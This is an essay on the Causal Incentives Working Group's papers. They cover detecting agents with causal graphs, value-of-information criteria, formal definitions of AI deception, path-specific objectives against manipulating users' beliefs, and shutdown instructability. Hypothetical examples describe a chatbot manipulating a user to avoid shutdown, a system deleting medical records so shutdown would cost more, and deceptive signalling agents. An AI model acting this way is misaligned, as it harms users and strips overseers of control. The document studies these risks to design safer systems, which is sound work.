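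The mistake is to treat A as an ordinary variable with a fixed rule, when training fits the actor's rule to the critic's estimates. How the critic estimates therefore influences how the actor chooses, and this influence builds up over many steps. A CID of a single step cannot represent it.

Christiano's wording is not public. Kenton and colleagues cite a private communication and state the objection in terms of the instrumental control incentive, which the group had not yet defined publicly in 2019. The group's 2019 test for an intervention incentive would have given a different result on the same diagram. That test required only a path from a variable to the utility, and both S and R lead to W. So the published objection probably restates what Christiano said in later terminology.

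Kenton and colleagues also do not say that the objection prompted their paper, and Christiano is not among the six people they thank. They begin with the more general complaint that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification. Christiano's example is an earlier and clear case of this, so it probably helped motivate the work, though this is an inference.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

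*Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock is not an agent, even if it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

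By this definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because nothing changes it after training.

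They express this definition with a mechanised causal graph, an idea adapted from Lewis Hammond and colleagues' then-unpublished work on causal games. The graph has an extra node for each variable, representing the rule that determines it. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy. Unlike most causal models, these graphs allow arrows between rules. An arrow from the rule for some part of the world to a policy means that the policy would change if that part of the world worked differently.

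### The mouse and the cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

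If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. The same formula gives its best choice in other conditions:

| p, chance of moving as intended | q, chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
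| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

The mechanised causal graph adds three nodes, for the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. Arrows run from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the policy, because a large enough change in either can change the best choice. In the last row, the floor is more slippery than at first, but the mouse should still go right.

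The mouse also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that it plays the game many times and learns from earlier rounds. A change to a rule applies to every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. But if an experimenter changes only a variable, such as the mouse's position in one round after it has finished learning, the mouse's policy stays the same.

### From experiments to decisions and utilities

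The first algorithm builds the mechanised causal graph from experiments. It takes two variables at a time, treating rules as variables too, and holds all the others fixed by intervention. It then changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it responds under at least one setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow. For the mouse, the algorithm keeps the iciness fixed, changes the cheese from being mostly on the right to mostly on the left, and finds that the policy changes.

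These arrows alone do not show what the mouse is after, because its policy responds to both the iciness and the cheese. The algorithm therefore looks for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal edges. An arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's rule still responds to W's rule when W no longer affects anything further along.
- V's rule stops responding when V itself no longer affects anything further along.

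If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the iciness is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese distribution is terminal because it passes both tests. For the first, U affects nothing downstream, so there is nothing to disconnect. For the second, a mouse whose choice doesn't affect its position has no reason to adapt to the cheese.

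The second algorithm turns the result into a CID. If a terminal edge runs from W's rule to V's rule, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their rules. For the mouse, it finds one decision, D, and one utility, U, and correctly leaves the position as an ordinary variable. A third algorithm converts a CID into a mechanised causal graph.

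Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct CID under five assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent acts optimally after every intervention and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any way. Agents must also break ties consistently, so their policies never change without a reason.

The proof that the algorithms find every decision reuses the copying technique from the group's completeness proof for control incentives. Along a path from a decision D to a utility U, the experimenters make U equal D, so the agent chooses 1. They then reverse the rule for U, so that U is 1 when D is 0, and the agent switches to 0. The algorithm records an arrow from U's rule to the policy. The arrow is terminal because, if the experimenters disconnect D from everything further along, all policies give the same utility and the agent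 has no reason to switch.

The paper also gives cases where an assumption fails. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to learn, and both have the same utility. The second algorithm connects all their decisions through that utility and reports a single agent. In another example, one agent's decision affects a second agent's utility but has no path to the first agent's own utility, which depends on what the second agent does. The first agent could still gain by adopting a policy that the second would respond to, but the algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as ordinary variables.

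### What the answer leaves open

In the actor-critic system, the first algorithm finds an arrow from the rule for the state to the critic's policy, because the critic needs different estimates if actions affect the state differently. It finds no direct arrow from that rule to the actor's policy, because the actor's choice stays the same as long as the critic does. But the actor's policy responds to the critic's, so a change in how the world works affects the actor through the critic, an influence the misleading diagram leaves out.

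The terminal edges run from the rule for W to the critic's policy and from the rule for Y to the actor's. The second algorithm therefore identifies two agents: a critic with decision Q and utility W, and an actor with decision A and utility Y. The corrected diagram has the same arrows between the six variables as the misleading one, but A is now a decision and Y is its utility.

Removing the false conclusion doesn't establish the true one, because the group had defined instrumental control incentives only for a single agent and the test no longer applies. Applying it to each agent separately would not help, since neither agent's path to its own utility includes the state or the reward. The actor's only path runs directly from A to Y, and the critic's runs from Q through Y to W. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the field needs an incentive concept for several agents that captures the influence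 the actor and critic exert jointly.

They also offer a simpler diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. It has one agent, with A as its decision and R as its utility, and the usual test correctly finds instrumental control incentives on S and R. Both diagrams describe the same system accurately, but a modeller who doesn't already know the answer has no formal rule for choosing the simpler one.

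*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Hammond and colleagues, still lists incentives in games with several agents as an important next step. They suggest asking whether a given agent has a given incentive in some rational outcome of the game. This test would extend the theory but may not be enough for the actor-critic system, where neither component has the incentive by itself.

### A doubt about the group's own example

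*Agent Incentives* says that a recommendation system rewarded for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions has no instrumental control incentive on the user's changed opinions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues also revisit this example and point out that the conclusion depends on where the click predictions come from.

Companies commonly train such a model on past clicks. If users start to react differently to recommended posts, the data change, which changes the rule that predicts clicks and then the policy the system learns. In the mechanised causal graph, one arrow leads from the rule for changed opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and another leads from there to the policy. By the paper's definition, the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. If designers obtain the predictions by another procedure, as the group probably intended,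 the first arrow is absent. The original CID is the same in both cases.

Kenton and colleagues write that this casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis, and they name six papers that apply it, four of them by members of the group. They say the analysis is safe if no arrows lead into the rule of any variable except a decision. This condition is often reasonable, but a designer has to check it, and an ordinary CID does not contain the information needed to do so.

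Holtman had raised a related problem on the forum in 2021, noting that pooled click data mix original opinions with changed ones. The paper cites neither him nor Armstrong and Gorman, so the overlap is not evidence that their discussion influenced it. The paper does cite four other Alignment Forum posts, mostly as earlier accounts of agency. In one of them, Scott Garrabrant describes agents as a way for the future to influence the past. Kenton and colleagues consider this close to their own definition, because the arrows from the rules for outcomes to the policy run against the order of events.

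### Four tellings of the paper

Kenton and colleagues put the preprint of *Discovering Agents* on arXiv on 17 August 2022 and corrected some typos a week later. On 18 August DeepMind published a blog post by the same six authors, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), and Zachary Kenton, under the username zac_kenton (2022), published a companion post on the Alignment Forum with the same title as the paper. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023, and the AAAI conference reprinted the abstract in its 2024 proceedings as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*.

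| | Preprint | DeepMind blog | Forum post | Journal abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse example | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actor-critic system and Christiano | Yes | No | Yes | Only "previous confusions" |
| Need for a multi-agent incentive concept | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Labels depend on the choice of variables | Yes, with an example | No | Yes, briefly | "Given a set of variables" |
| Doubt about the recommendation system | Yes | No | No | No |

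The blog post is the simplest of the four. It begins by explaining what a CID is, uses the mouse and cheese as its only worked example, and presents the algorithms mainly through pictures. It mentions earlier confusions that the paper resolves but doesn't describe them. It also drops "roughly" from the definition of an agent, a word that the preprint, the forum post and the journal abstract all keep.

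Much of the forum post has the same wording as the blog post, but zac_kenton begins with the danger of systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. He adds the link to Dennett, the comparison with the rock, and the whole actor-critic case, including Christiano's objection and the part that remains unsolved. He leaves out the paper's doubt about the recommendation system, although forum readers had argued about that example the year before.

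The preprint has material for other academic readers that neither post includes. It discusses the common assumption in causal machine learning that changing the rule for one variable leaves the rules for all others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues show that this assumption fails for an agent's policy, which responds to other rules. Data about societies, or from reinforcement learning systems during training, are therefore likely to violate it. The preprint also contains the proofs and the cases where the algorithms go wrong.

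The three texts from August 2022 differ slightly in how usable they say the method is. The preprint's conclusion says that the experimental process can show whether something is an agent "in principle and under some assumptions". The forum post omits this qualification, and the blog post says only that the process can "help assess" whether a system contains an agent.

The journal abstract is narrower than the preprint's. The preprint abstract describes an algorithm for "discovering agents from empirical data". In the version that AAAI reprinted, the algorithm discovers "the presence of agents" and does so "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Reviewers may have asked for these words, but they could also have come from the body of the preprint, which already stated the assumptions, from the blog post, whose title already referred to an agent being "present", or from forum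 readers, who had questioned the choice of variables in the meantime. The arXiv version still has the broader abstract.

### Carey's objection and Algon's question

Ryan Carey, a founder of the working group, had commented on the paper before its release. Under zac_kenton's post he wrote that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into rules and the events they govern. A physical system does not come with this division, so somebody has to decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the action's effects. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the paper brought some conceptual clarity, but mostly showed "how hard it is to identify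 agents".

Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, and said the authors should perhaps have drawn more attention to an appendix that derives the division from a repeated game. The appendix describes an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payoff. Its policy in the second round depends on the option it picked and the payoff it received in the first. When the modeller merges the rounds, the rules are what stays the same across rounds and the events are what happens within each one.

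This answer works well for systems that learn between well-separated rounds, which includes much of reinforcement learning. It is less helpful for an ant, because the modeller first has to decide what a round is. A language model that revises its plan mid-conversation while its weights stay fixed raises the same difficulty, because it adapts only if we take its policy to be the current plan rather than the weights.

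Everitt gave the same answer for the reflex and the ant that the paper gives for the thermostat. If humans had evolved under other conditions, their spinal reflexes would also be different, so he attributed the reflex to a decision by evolution. This applies the definition consistently, but it assigns agency to the process that produced the animal rather than to the animal. Everitt said he wanted to think more about "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed, and Carey's question about representations remained open.

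Another reader, Algon, had found a few years earlier that working out causal graphs took a lot of computation, and asked how much this method needs. Kenton said he had not considered this in detail but estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. He added that other algorithms may be faster and that modellers could combine variables to reduce their number.

His estimate fits the number of pairs to test, but each pair can require many experiments. To conclude that an arrow is absent, the algorithm in the paper has to try every setting of all the other variables. With ten variables and their ten rules, each with only two settings, there are 380 ordered pairs and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings of the rest for each pair, or about 100 million comparisons. After each change to a rule, the agent also has to learn again before anyone can measure its new policy. For a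 large AI system, that could mean repeating the training.

Kenton expected that combining variables would change how many agents a system was found to contain, but not whether it was found to contain any. He said he had no results on this. In the preprint, Kenton and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers agents.

Everitt instead told Algon that he saw the main value of this work, and of CIDs in general, as conceptual clarification, and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, a reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to causal experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put his point slightly too strongly. He replied that being able to run the experiment in principle matters because it grounds the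 reasoning, even if nobody runs it.

The actor-critic case supports him. Kenton and colleagues found the right diagram by reasoning about what the experiments would show, without running any. The reply therefore answers Algon's question, but it requires a more modest reading of the claim to discover agents from data. It does not answer Carey's objection. A conceptual tool does not need a fast algorithm, but two people who apply it to the same system and get different answers should be able to tell why. The definition does not ensure this, because it does not settle which variables are rules.

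The paper openly accepts some of this dependence. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only correctness makes it the utility. Each label makes sense for the variables in that model. But here the modeller only chooses which variables to include, whereas Carey's objection concerns how to classify them afterwards.

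### Further criticism on LessWrong and a later paper

The longest critique, by Roman Leventov, is on LessWrong but not on the Alignment Forum. He argued that the boundary between rules and events is unclear even in the paper's own examples. For instance, he thought the recommendation system's model of a user looked like a rule, but the paper draws it as an ordinary variable. He also objected to the assumption that policies stay fixed within a round, because people can change their policy after a single event and others who know this will take it into account. For the actor-critic system, he preferred a diagram with one agent, in which the critic's estimates are part of the rule for choosing the action. This diagram would avoid the need for a multi-agent incentive concept in this case, but the definition does not dictate this choice either.

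A reader also noticed that the post contradicted itself about which arrows are terminal, and a reply in the *Discovering Agents* thread confirmed that the text now had the correct wording.

MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later made Carey's central point in print. In an appendix to their NeurIPS paper on goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues write that *Discovering Agents* did not define what makes a variable a mechanism, their term for a rule. A modeller can describe the same mouse with or without such variables, but the earlier algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. They also call that algorithm theoretical rather than practical. They thank Carey for feedback, so his objection may have influenced them, but they do not credit him with this point.

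Their alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random, and it needs no division into rules and events. For example, suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.69, while the best prediction that assumes the mouse wants the cheese gives −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

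The new measure comes in degrees and is easy to compute for small problems. Unlike the 2022 definition, however, it depends on how a system behaves in the circumstances where researchers observe it, so its results may not hold in others. MacDermott and colleagues call this its main drawback and suggest measuring behaviour under interventions as well.

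## What peer review and doctoral study favoured

In 2021, replying to criticism from Paul Christiano in an online discussion, Ryan Carey conceded that the Causal Incentives Working Group had engaged little with safety problems over the previous year. He wrote that this was partly because the projects had to fit within people's PhDs, and he expected the same for the coming year. Carey co-founded the group and was a doctoral student himself, so his reply is the most direct evidence that academic requirements influenced what the group studied.

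He did not mention reviewers, and he gave PhDs as only part of the explanation. He also wrote that the group could now study safety more because it had finished some of its basic framework.

Christiano doubted that anyone could remove every troublesome control incentive from a useful AI system, and Carey agreed. His more modest aim was to use those tools to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive to influence them or why that was impossible under realistic assumptions. He thought an impossibility proof would also be useful because it could justify spending more on approaches based on learning.

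Reviewers' influence is harder to trace. AAAI does not publish its reviews. ICLR does, and NeurIPS publishes those of accepted papers, so a reader can look there for requests and replies. The finished ICLR, NeurIPS, UAI and ICML papers don't show what reviewers asked for or what changed as a result, so without the reviews, any claim that reviewers shaped them is an inference.

Differences between versions of a paper don't always show what peer review required. The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues appears in the ICML proceedings as *General agents need world models*, with three authors. The arXiv version is titled *General agents contain world models* and has four. "Contain" is closer to the theorem, which shows that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour. But the proceedings kept "need", so the new title was evidently not a condition of acceptance.

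### Complete tests for more than one decision

*Agent Incentives* had given complete graphical criteria for diagrams with a single decision, but many AI systems make a series of decisions. Researchers had proposed several tests for the value of information in such cases, but nobody had proved one complete, so for some diagrams it was unknown whether a particular observation could ever be useful. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) settled the question for a large class of diagrams.

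Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed the test in 2000 and proved it sound. The modeller examines each information link in turn. If the observation is d-separated from every utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and its other observations, the link is useless and the modeller deletes it. One deletion can make another link useless, so the modeller repeats the process until no useless links remain. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

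Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that the test is also complete for observations of ordinary variables, meaning that if a link survives, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the observation valuable. Their theorem requires the diagram to be soluble, so that the agent can find the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Agents that remember all their past decisions and observations meet this condition, as do some that forget.

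The proof for one decision does not extend directly to more than one. Suppose a coin lands on 0 or 1, and the agent gets a point if its second decision matches the coin. If the agent sees the coin before each decision, the first look gains it nothing, because only the second decision scores and the agent sees the coin again before making it. This game therefore cannot show that the first observation is valuable, even if the diagram allows it to be.

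The proof adds a task that forces the agent to use the first observation. A simple version has two hidden random bits, at positions 0 and 1. The agent's first decision picks a position. Before its second decision, the agent sees the coin and the bit at that position. It then names a position and says which bit is there. It gets one point if the bit is right and another if the position it names matches the coin.

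If the agent sees the coin before its first decision, it picks the matching position, learns the bit there and always gets 2 points. Otherwise it has to pick a position blindly. Half the time it picks the right one and gets 2 points. The rest of the time, its best option is to name the position that matches the coin and guess the bit, which gives 1.5 points on average. Its overall average is 1.75 points, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25 points even though the agent sees it again later.

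For longer series of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues arranged many such tasks in a tree and solved them from the last decision back to the first. Tasks that share variables can interfere with each other, so the researchers copied variables and deleted arrows, then proved that any value of information in the altered diagram carries over to the original.

The safety example in van Merwijk and colleagues' paper is brief. In it, a human suggests an action to an AI system at each step. The test keeps the links from these suggestions, so they can be valuable to the system. This result makes precise an earlier claim that an obedient robot can learn what is rewarding from a person's orders, but it gives designers no new advice. Van Merwijk and colleagues did point to safety analyses that had used similar results for single decisions, and they added the test to the group's software. AAAI's record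 for the paper has the keyword "Reasoning Under Uncertainty".

Carey's thesis goes on to diagrams that are not soluble, where an agent may forget things that matter. In his simplest example, the agent sees a coin before its first decision, but sees only that decision before making its second. It gets 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always get 1 by using its first decision to record the coin, but would get 1/2 on average if it couldn't see that decision later. Existing tests could not determine whether seeing the first decision might be valuable in this diagram, although the answer is easy to find by hand.

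Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans generalised the example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. They proved that one condition of a stronger test, which Lee and Elias Bareinboim had published in 2020, is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. Whether the other conditions are necessary remains open. The thesis lists the paper as in review, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2024.

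These papers fit the claim about academic norms well. Reviewers and examiners can check a proof, and after one paper gives a complete criterion for one class of diagrams, the next can address a larger class. The paper on insoluble decision problems gives faster computation as its first reason for wanting such a criterion, followed by fairness and then AI safety. Carey writes in his closing chapter that progress towards a complete criterion is "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety.

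### Fairness and game theory

One of the twenty papers listed on the Causal Incentives Working Group's website is mainly about fairness. According to the group, this 2022 AAAI paper by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues shows that training can encourage unfair predictions even when the labels, the outcomes a model learns to predict, are completely fair. For example, suppose 60% of men and 60% of women would succeed in a job. An employer can tell from its data exactly which men would succeed, but the data don't help it tell which women would. The most accurate model then predicts success for 60% of the men and all of the women.

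Fairness may have been an easier subject to publish than loss of control over AI. Carey notes that some experts consider control risks unrealistic or a distraction from fairness, and a reviewer who agrees with them can still value a fairness result. But the same theory applies to both subjects. Its test for a response incentive is relevant to each because a hiring model should not respond to an applicant's gender, while an AI system should respond to its overseer's instructions. One aim of Carey's thesis was to examine how fairness relates to safety.

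The website also lists three papers mainly about game theory, by Lewis Hammond, James Fox and others. A 2023 paper on agents with imperfect memory has the most conventional subject of the three, covering correlated equilibria and the computational difficulty of solving games. The Causal Incentives Working Group says it won the best paper award at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

The group also had a safety reason to study games. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano described one agent that predicts the world and another that optimises the first agent's predictions about its actions. He thought the pair had an incentive to manipulate the world, and that the group's methods would not easily capture this incentive. This is essentially his objection about actor-critic systems. The group replied that its work on incentives with several agents was meant for such cases.

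Carey explains in his thesis why tests for a single agent may go wrong when other agents are present. If another agent acts rationally, its behaviour is more predictable, and a test that used this could rule out more incentives. But if the other agent anticipates the first agent's policy and responds to it, the policy can have effects that no arrow in the original diagram represents. The single-agent test may then rule out an incentive that exists.

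### Deception, from definition to experiments

Francis Rhys Ward's work on deception went through several versions, and experiments appear to have come late. *A causal perspective on AI deception in games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defined incentives to signal and deceive and gave examples of deceptive agents. *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, 2022), a workshop paper, tested a definition against examples. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), a three-page extended abstract for AAMAS, also tested a definition against examples and reported no experiments.

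In the definition, which comes from philosophy, deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Ward and colleagues wanted to apply this to AI systems without claiming that the systems have minds, so they defined belief and intention through behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would if it knew the statement were true, and would act differently if it knew the statement were false. It intends to influence a variable if that influence is the reason for its decision.

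In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

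In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. When the weak signaller defends, the target doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it knew the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the weak signaller has deceived it.

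Ward and colleagues also checked that the definition doesn't count honest mistakes as deception. A tennis umpire who makes a wrong call misleads a player but believes the call. A submarine that sends the correct location of a minefield over a noisy channel may cause a false belief, but not intentionally.

The signaller defends regardless of its strength, so under the behavioural definition of belief it has no belief about its strength, even though it observes it. The definition correctly implies that a weak signaller does not believe it is strong, but it implies the same about a strong one. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs.

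The full paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, appeared at NeurIPS later in 2023, with Everitt added as an author. The Causal Incentives Working Group summarises it as a formal definition of intent and deception with graphical criteria, plus experiments on reinforcement learning and language models "to illustrate", so the experiments supported a conceptual paper.

Submitting to a machine-learning conference, where experiments are common, may have encouraged Ward and colleagues to add them. But a full paper also has much more space than a three-page abstract, and they had already written that they would next pursue a solution to deception, so the order of the versions doesn't show which explanation is right.

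Other papers suggest that reviewers did not insist on experiments. ICLR selected Richens and Everitt's proof about robust agents for an oral presentation. UAI accepted Carey and Everitt's paper on human control, which is part of a thesis that Carey says contains no AI experiments.

Ward's case also shows that doctoral study did not always lead away from safety. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a British doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI funded him, so his programme explicitly included the subject.

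### Objectives that ignore some effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) directly addressed the safety problem of how to train a system to pursue a goal without using certain things as a means to it. For instance, a company may want a recommendation system to attract clicks, but not by changing its users' political beliefs. AAAI published the paper in the same year as the work on value of information.

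Farquhar and colleagues call such beliefs delicate. It is hard to write a reward for them, and an agent that tries to influence them can easily do harm. There may be no agreed ranking of political beliefs, or it may be unethical for a company to impose one. In other cases a designer knows what to reward but cannot enforce it, for example because the agent can tamper with the mechanism that computes the reward. Rewarding influence on a market price may be illegal.

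Their solution is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate variables. The designer chooses a default action and works out what the delicate variables would have been after it. The agent then receives credit for its real action as if those variables had kept their default values. For an action a, a default action ā and delicate variables Z, the agent maximises the expected value of

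U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā stands for the values that Z would have taken after ā.

In the recommendation example from the 2020 preprint, the political post gets the most clicks because it polarises the user. If the apolitical post is the default, the path-specific objective gives the political post 0.5 expected clicks instead of 0.8, because it counts only the clicks the post would get if the user had not become polarised. The apolitical post gets 0.6, so the system recommends it.

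The choice of default matters. Suppose the political post were the default and a polarised user also clicked on apolitical posts 60% of the time. The objective would then be calculated for a polarised user, and the political post would score 0.8, so the system would recommend it. This would change the user's opinion, even though the system would still have no incentive to change it.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues also require delicate variables to be stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm them by accident. They compare such variables to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut even if someone uses it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter influences in many directions. They say that proving stability is an open problem.

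They cite Armstrong and Gorman's 2021 objection about variables that share information. They relate it to stability and say that earlier methods had relied on similar assumptions without acknowledging them. The citation is evidence that the objection reached a reviewed paper, but it does not show whether the objection affected the choice of topic.

The paper also makes a more academic contribution by bringing several existing proposals under one definition, including methods to prevent reward tampering and to stop a system from shifting the data it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach in a simulated recommendation environment built by other researchers. Carey later summarised the result as a lower rate of change in users' preferences, at least in a toy model. Designers would find the approach harder to apply outside simulation, because experiments generally cannot identify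 path-specific effects that extend beyond one time step.

### Human control over shutdown

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) came closest to the aim Carey had stated two years earlier. It studied corrigibility, which means accepting correction from a human overseer without improperly influencing the overseer's instructions, and concentrated on a single instruction, to shut down.

Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking. The person is equally likely to benefit from the conversation or to be worse off for it. They get a utility of 1 if a beneficial conversation continues, −1 if a harmful one continues and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The person asks it to shut down if the conversation is harmful, but the chatbot can manipulate them into making the opposite request. These rules give the following results:

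| Chatbot's policy | If the conversation is beneficial | If it is harmful | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Does not manipulate, never shuts down | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

Obedience alone is therefore not enough. A chatbot that obeys manipulated instructions does worse for the person than one that ignores instructions altogether. Carey and Everitt set three conditions, and they call an agent that meets them all shutdown instructable:

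- **Obedience:** if the human asks for shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect to be better off with the system shut down. The agent has to ensure that this holds.
- **Caution:** if the system were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

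The caution condition rules out a case that the first two conditions allow. Suppose a system deletes every other copy of a person's medical records, so that shutting it down would do more harm than leaving it on. A vigilant person may then never ask for shutdown, so the system can meet the first two conditions even though it has left the person worse off.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. When the human asks for shutdown, an obedient system produces the shutdown outcome. When a vigilant human doesn't ask, they can expect to do at least as well as with shutdown. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution means that their expected utility in that case is at least 0.

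In 2021 Carey wanted to prove either how to remove the incentive to influence a variable such as a shutdown button, or why this was impossible. Earlier work had shown that a method called utility indifference removes the instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction itself. The designer gives the agent a compensating reward if the human asks for shutdown, calculated so that the agent gains nothing by preventing the request.

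*Human Control* shows that removing this incentive isn't enough. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working, to avoid creating other agents that resist shutdown, or to make sure the human is well informed. A refined version, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown but still no reason to inform the human properly. Another proposal has the system learn the human's values by observing the human's behaviour. Such a system may ignore instructions if the human acts irrationally or if it starts with inaccurate assumptions about those values.

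Carey and Everitt went beyond the 2021 aim in one respect, by defining what safe shutdown requires instead of asking only about incentives. They did not prove that control is impossible, the other outcome Carey had considered. They proposed an algorithm that constrains the agent to meet the three conditions. It guarantees shutdown instructability, but only if the agent understands caution, human vigilance and what counts as shutting down, all of which Carey and Everitt called subtle concepts.

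The paper is also the fourth chapter of Carey's thesis. A reviewed conference and a statistics doctorate both accepted explicit work on AI control, at least by 2023. This fits Carey's prediction that the group could study safety more once it had built its framework, and fits less well with the idea that academic norms kept the subject out.

### Carey's case for starting from problems

In the closing chapter of his thesis, Carey asks why only a handful of researchers had used incentive concepts in practical experiments. His main answer is that designers often lack the necessary causal knowledge. To stop a recommendation system from manipulating preferences, for example, they need to know how the system models that manipulation or how preferences would develop without it. Most advanced AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. A redesigned system may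 also perform worse.

Another limit comes from the definitions. The group's incentive concepts compare what happens under one decision with what would have happened in exactly the same circumstances under another, and no experiment can observe both. This matters little if a designer only wants to use the arrows of a diagram to rule out an incentive, but it makes the strength of an incentive hard to measure.

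The strength of an incentive often matters for safety. A graphical criterion can show that an incentive is absent, but not whether one is slight or overwhelming. Carey writes that obedience, vigilance and caution depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, which the arrows in the graph do not show.

He concludes that future work should start from safety problems and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop concepts and then look for applications. One example he gives is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could show which observations affect an optimal decision, but researchers would also need to know how much each observation matters and whether the system can explain itself.

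This advice amounts to a criticism of some of the group's own work, especially the series of complete criteria. Carey does not blame reviewers or the requirements of a doctorate for the earlier emphasis on tools. He considers the thesis successful in developing theoretical tools but only partly successful, so far, in applying them to safe AI design.

### Other reasons for the same choices

The researchers' own preferences explain much of the pattern. Shortly before the paper on path-specific objectives appeared, a member of the group wrote in an online discussion that one of the group's major goals was to analyse different problems with consistent definitions in a shared framework. He gave the paper as an example because it would organise several existing safety papers. A group with this goal would probably have written many exact definitions whatever its reviewers wanted.

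The interest in complete criteria is also older than the working group. The first preprint, written by DeepMind researchers in 2019, tried to state exactly which incentives a diagram allows. Everitt, who was not a doctoral student, co-wrote eighteen of the twenty papers on the website, including those on value of information, fairness, path-specific incentives and human control. The need to complete a PhD therefore cannot fully explain the choice of any of these subjects. DeepMind may have encouraged some of them, but the fact that it employed one of the authors is weak evidence of that.

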